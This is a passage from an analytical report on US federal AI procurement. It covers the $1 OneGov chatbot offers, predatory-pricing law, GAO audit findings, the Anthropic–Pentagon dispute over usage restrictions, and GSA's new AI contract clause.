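The evidence linking the new contract to the $1 offer is strong but circumstantial. HHS adopted Claude across the department after Anthropic made the offer, and issued its notice 12 days before the offer ended. Bruce connects the two events. HHS did not specify in the notice which agreement the new contract would continue, and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

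The planned competition may not help small AI companies much either. HHS describes it as a purchase of "Enterprise Frontier SI Models and Advanced Features" from several suppliers. If "frontier" has its usual meaning, only a handful of companies make such models, and smaller ones could take part only by reselling them or building products on them.

### Would the offers count as predatory pricing?

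The Ask Sage protests relied on procurement law and made no antitrust claim. The antitrust standard is still useful for judging the complaint because it distinguishes harm to one competitor from harm to competition. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a company alleging predatory pricing must show that its rival's price is below an appropriate measure of the rival's own costs, and that the rival has a realistic prospect of recovering its losses by charging more later.

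In that case, Brown & Williamson had cut its prices on generic cigarettes, and a competitor accused it of trying to force prices back up across the industry. The Court accepted that a jury could find the company had sold below cost for 18 months. But Brown & Williamson had only about 12 per cent of the cigarette market, so it could not raise prices by itself. It needed the other large manufacturers to follow without an explicit agreement, and the Court found too little evidence that they would.

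The dollar offers almost certainly meet the first condition. Recovery is much harder to show. It means charging more than a competitive market would allow for long enough to make up the loss. An ordinary profit on later sales would not be enough. If OpenAI tried this, agencies could turn to Anthropic, xAI or Google, whose promotional price is still in force. A customer that behaves like HHS gives its supplier more room to raise prices, but a six-month contract with one department falls far short of giving a supplier control of a market.

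There are so few labs that they could conceivably all keep prices high without agreeing to. But their models and prices change every few months, which makes a common price hard to maintain. A predatory-pricing claim would therefore probably fail on the evidence known so far.

Ask Sage, which is outside the group, could still lose an agency's business to four cheap chatbots, even if none of the four labs ever recovered its losses. Whether agencies would lose too depends on what the smaller company would have gone on to offer. They would lose little if it would have resold much the same models at a higher price, but if it would have built something the labs neglect, such as tools for export-controlled work, they could lose a product they would later have wanted to buy.

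### Senator Warren's proposals for the Pentagon

Congress has considered rules to protect competition when the military buys AI. In May 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt reintroduced a bill they had first proposed in December 2024. According to *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025), a statement from Warren's office, the bill would apply when the Defense Department buys AI or cloud services from companies that earn at least $50 million a year from the department. The department would have to hold a competition, keep exclusive rights over the use of government data and reduce the barriers facing small businesses. It would also have to report every four years on competition and concentration in the AI industry.

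Later that month Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking how the department planned to prevent lock-in and promote competition. She gave him until 11 June to reply (*Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting*, 2025). Neither the letter nor the bill concerns OneGov, and both came more than two months before the first dollar offer. The questions senators asked GSA that July about free trials on AI.gov are more relevant.

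The bill's revenue threshold would be an awkward model for OneGov, because a company that charges each agency a dollar earns almost nothing from the offer. The threshold would miss that company unless it had other large government contracts. A rule for promotional prices would have to use the number of employees covered or the normal price of the licences.

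## Do the deals give AI companies influence over government?

Critics worry that cheap AI will bring its makers closer to officials, let them shape what agencies buy and leave them in control of how the government uses their tools. There is little evidence that the $1 price bought access. There is better evidence that vendors shape purchases, though most of it predates the offers. Control over use led to an open conflict in 2026, in which the government retaliated harshly.

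### Access to officials

AI executives were courting the Trump administration while GSA negotiated the offers. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stood beside the president to announce Stargate, a huge data-centre project. On 4 September 2025, two weeks after the Google offer, Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai joined other technology executives at a White House dinner, where guests praised Trump on camera. According to campaign finance filings, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in the second half of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee.

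None of this shows that the companies won favours by charging $1. They also wanted electricity for data centres and lighter regulation, so they had reason to court the White House even without OneGov. Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were not at the dinner, but Musk's company xAI still got its agreement three weeks later. Anthropic charged $1, as OpenAI did, and within seven months the president had ordered agencies to stop using its products.

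The offers probably create more access at lower levels of government, through the vendors' engineers and trainers, who learn what an agency might want next. That knowledge is useful to a sales team, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a policy.

### What agencies buy

The best evidence on purchasing is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 AI purchases by GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Some agencies went looking for the AI they wanted, but sometimes a vendor supplied AI that nobody had asked for. For instance, GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but GAO warned that without contract terms written for AI, they risk unexpected costs and models that become less reliable over time.

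Agencies also struggled to judge what vendors offered them. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, told GAO they had limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. A VA team buying a system to help assess benefits claims had trouble deciding how to compare bids.

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool to help communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing contract limited the AI terms they could add, so they couldn't require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the award.

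GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025, before the first dollar offer, so the study can't show what the offers did. It also can't show how common these problems are, because the auditors chose the 13 cases for variety. But an agency that orders through OneGov is in much the same position as FEMA was. It accepts terms that GSA has already negotiated, and it probably has less room to add its own.

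A $1 price may also remove a reason for officials to ask whether they need a product. In one of GAO's cases, the Army received proposals of around $300,000 per vehicle per year to license AI for a fleet of combat vehicles, or more than $500 million a year in total, so it refused and began exploring cheaper licences.

### Policy made by contract

Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that dependence on private AI moves policymaking out of Congress and ordinary rulemaking and into procurement. When an agency writes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments, and career civil servants do much of the work. When it buys an AI system, it may settle equally important questions in a contract. For example, if an agency uses a model to decide which benefit claims need a closer look, the way it sets up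 the model affects who waits longest for a payment, but the public never gets to comment on the settings.

Governments have outsourced work for decades, but Goodwin and Salem think outsourcing to AI is more serious. Agencies buy AI as general-purpose "intelligence", whereas even the security company Blackwater had a fairly well-defined job in Iraq. People also tend to trust AI recommendations even when they know the system may be wrong. Officials can therefore hand over one decision after another without choosing to hand over all of them.

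*What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that whether a contractor can restrict the government's use of its product is an old question, and that the answer depends on how the agency buys, the type of contract and the terms it negotiates. Tillipman thinks the more serious failure is that agencies buying AI through commercial channels don't secure adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards.

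If that is right, agencies could fix part of the problem by negotiating better contracts. But the public would still have no say in them, so Goodwin and Salem want Congress to act. They suggest it bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the Defense Department to certify that it doesn't use AI for those purposes. In the longer term, they want civil servants to build the AI tools the government needs.

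### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department was about these two uses. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept it, but Anthropic refused on the 26th.

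On 3 March, four days after Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which let the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

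Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company also accused the administration of retaliating against it for its views on AI safety.

The Pentagon argued that a model with too many restrictions could shut down during a military operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan around a critical tool if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not for stopping civilian agencies from using Claude to draft memos or a defence contractor from using it on unrelated work.

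Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims in the case under the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, and she blocked the government-wide ban. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

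On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, for good or bad reasons. A company that openly restricts its own product could therefore count as a risk.

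Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, fears the same result. Henderson's reading seems to better fit a list that begins with sabotage, but the majority also thought the department deserved more deference on national security.

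On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, civilian agencies can buy Claude, and the Pentagon can exclude it from its systems.

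### Who has the stronger hand?

The dispute is also evidence that the government has more power over AI companies than they have over it. Anthropic told the courts that the Pentagon's designation had lost it billions of dollars in business. The OneGov deal, which it also lost, brought in only $1 per agency at the promotional price. The government's power came from its ability to threaten Anthropic's other sales, including those to private companies that work for the military. Civilian agencies replaced Claude within days or weeks.

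Goodwin and Salem think the government depends on Claude more than those quick replacements suggest. Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all build Claude into products that the government uses. Programmers also write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and nobody can reliably identify that software afterwards. They argue that if Claude really had been dangerous, the government would have been badly placed to respond. Their point about hidden uses is fair, but Anthropic keeps no control over old code that Claude helped to write.

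OpenAI accepted an "any lawful use" standard in its Pentagon contract, but Tillipman doubts that this is a clear win for the government. OpenAI provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and keeps control of their safety systems, so in practice it may restrict the military more than Anthropic's written bans would have. Officials can read a written ban and reject it before signing, but it is much harder for them to predict which requests a model will refuse after its next update.

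### GSA's contract clause

On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order, GSA released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for all Schedule contracts that include AI. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that GSA asked for comments through a routine update of the Schedule and not through formal rulemaking. Goodwin and Salem would later criticise this kind of policymaking by procurement, though in this case the government was dictating terms to the companies.

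The draft would have made vendors license their AI to the government for "all lawful purposes" and prohibited AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the licence the "most egregious" part of the draft, because the government interprets surveillance law loosely and has spied illegally before. EFF also objected that companies would have to disable safeguards they considered necessary.

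Tillipman (2026) took a more mixed view in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*. The draft dealt with real gaps, including weak exit rights, inadequate testing powers and unchecked dependence on vendors. But Tillipman thought GSA had put too much into one clause by combining these protections with rules about where AI could come from and politically motivated conditions on how it should behave.

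GSA published a revised draft in June, this time as a proposed formal rule. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed its narrower licence. Crowell & Moring noted in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that vendors would now get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ended a contract for cause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir still wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and that some companies warned they might have to sell to the government outside GSA. This gives the companies some leverage, because OneGov needs suppliers on GSA's Schedule to work.

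GSA issued the final version of the clause in late September as a "deviation", which lets the agency apply it while formal rulemaking continues. The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers can choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", and Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

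But GSA also gave the government more power to stop using a model. The June draft let an agency suspend use until the vendor fixed a performance problem. Agencies can now suspend use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must also tell the government within seven days if a material change makes a model significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate.

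It is less clear how far vendors can set their own limits on use. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause generally overrides conflicting terms of service. A vendor's ban on domestic surveillance would therefore fail if the clause still required a licence for all lawful purposes. Wiley mentions neither that licence nor the prohibition on refusals in its summary of the final text, so GSA may have dropped or softened both. If so, a vendor could keep its ban, and an agency that objected could suspend the product and buy another.

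An agency's protection against the cost of dropping a vendor depends heavily on what the agency paid. If the government ends an order because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor may owe the cost of removing the system, but GSA capped that liability at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. The cap would be 25 cents on a $1 order and $250,000 on an order for $1 million of tokens.

Will's summary also does not mention portability, an agency's ability to move its data and custom tools to another supplier. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies in a 2025 memo, M-25-22, to encourage bids that offer portability. But an agency ordering a ready-made chatbot through OneGov may have little chance to ask for more than GSA has negotiated.

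### How much depends on the price

Most of the struggle over control would have happened without the $1 offers. In July 2025, a month before the first offer, the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Its dispute with Anthropic concerned military uses unrelated to the discounted office chatbots. Any agency that relies on a model it doesn't run has to worry about what the vendor will allow, whether it pays $1 or full price.

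The price probably had more effect on how many people the vendors reached and how carefully agencies bought. At the old Schedule price, an agency would have had to decide which employees needed ChatGPT. For a dollar, it could give the chatbot to everyone and work out later what they would use it for. It also had little power to demand special terms from a company earning almost nothing from the order.

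Agencies that now pay by the token have more reason to negotiate and more to offer in return. If GSA published the orders, outsiders could check whether agencies that paid $1 got fewer protections than agencies that pay by the token.
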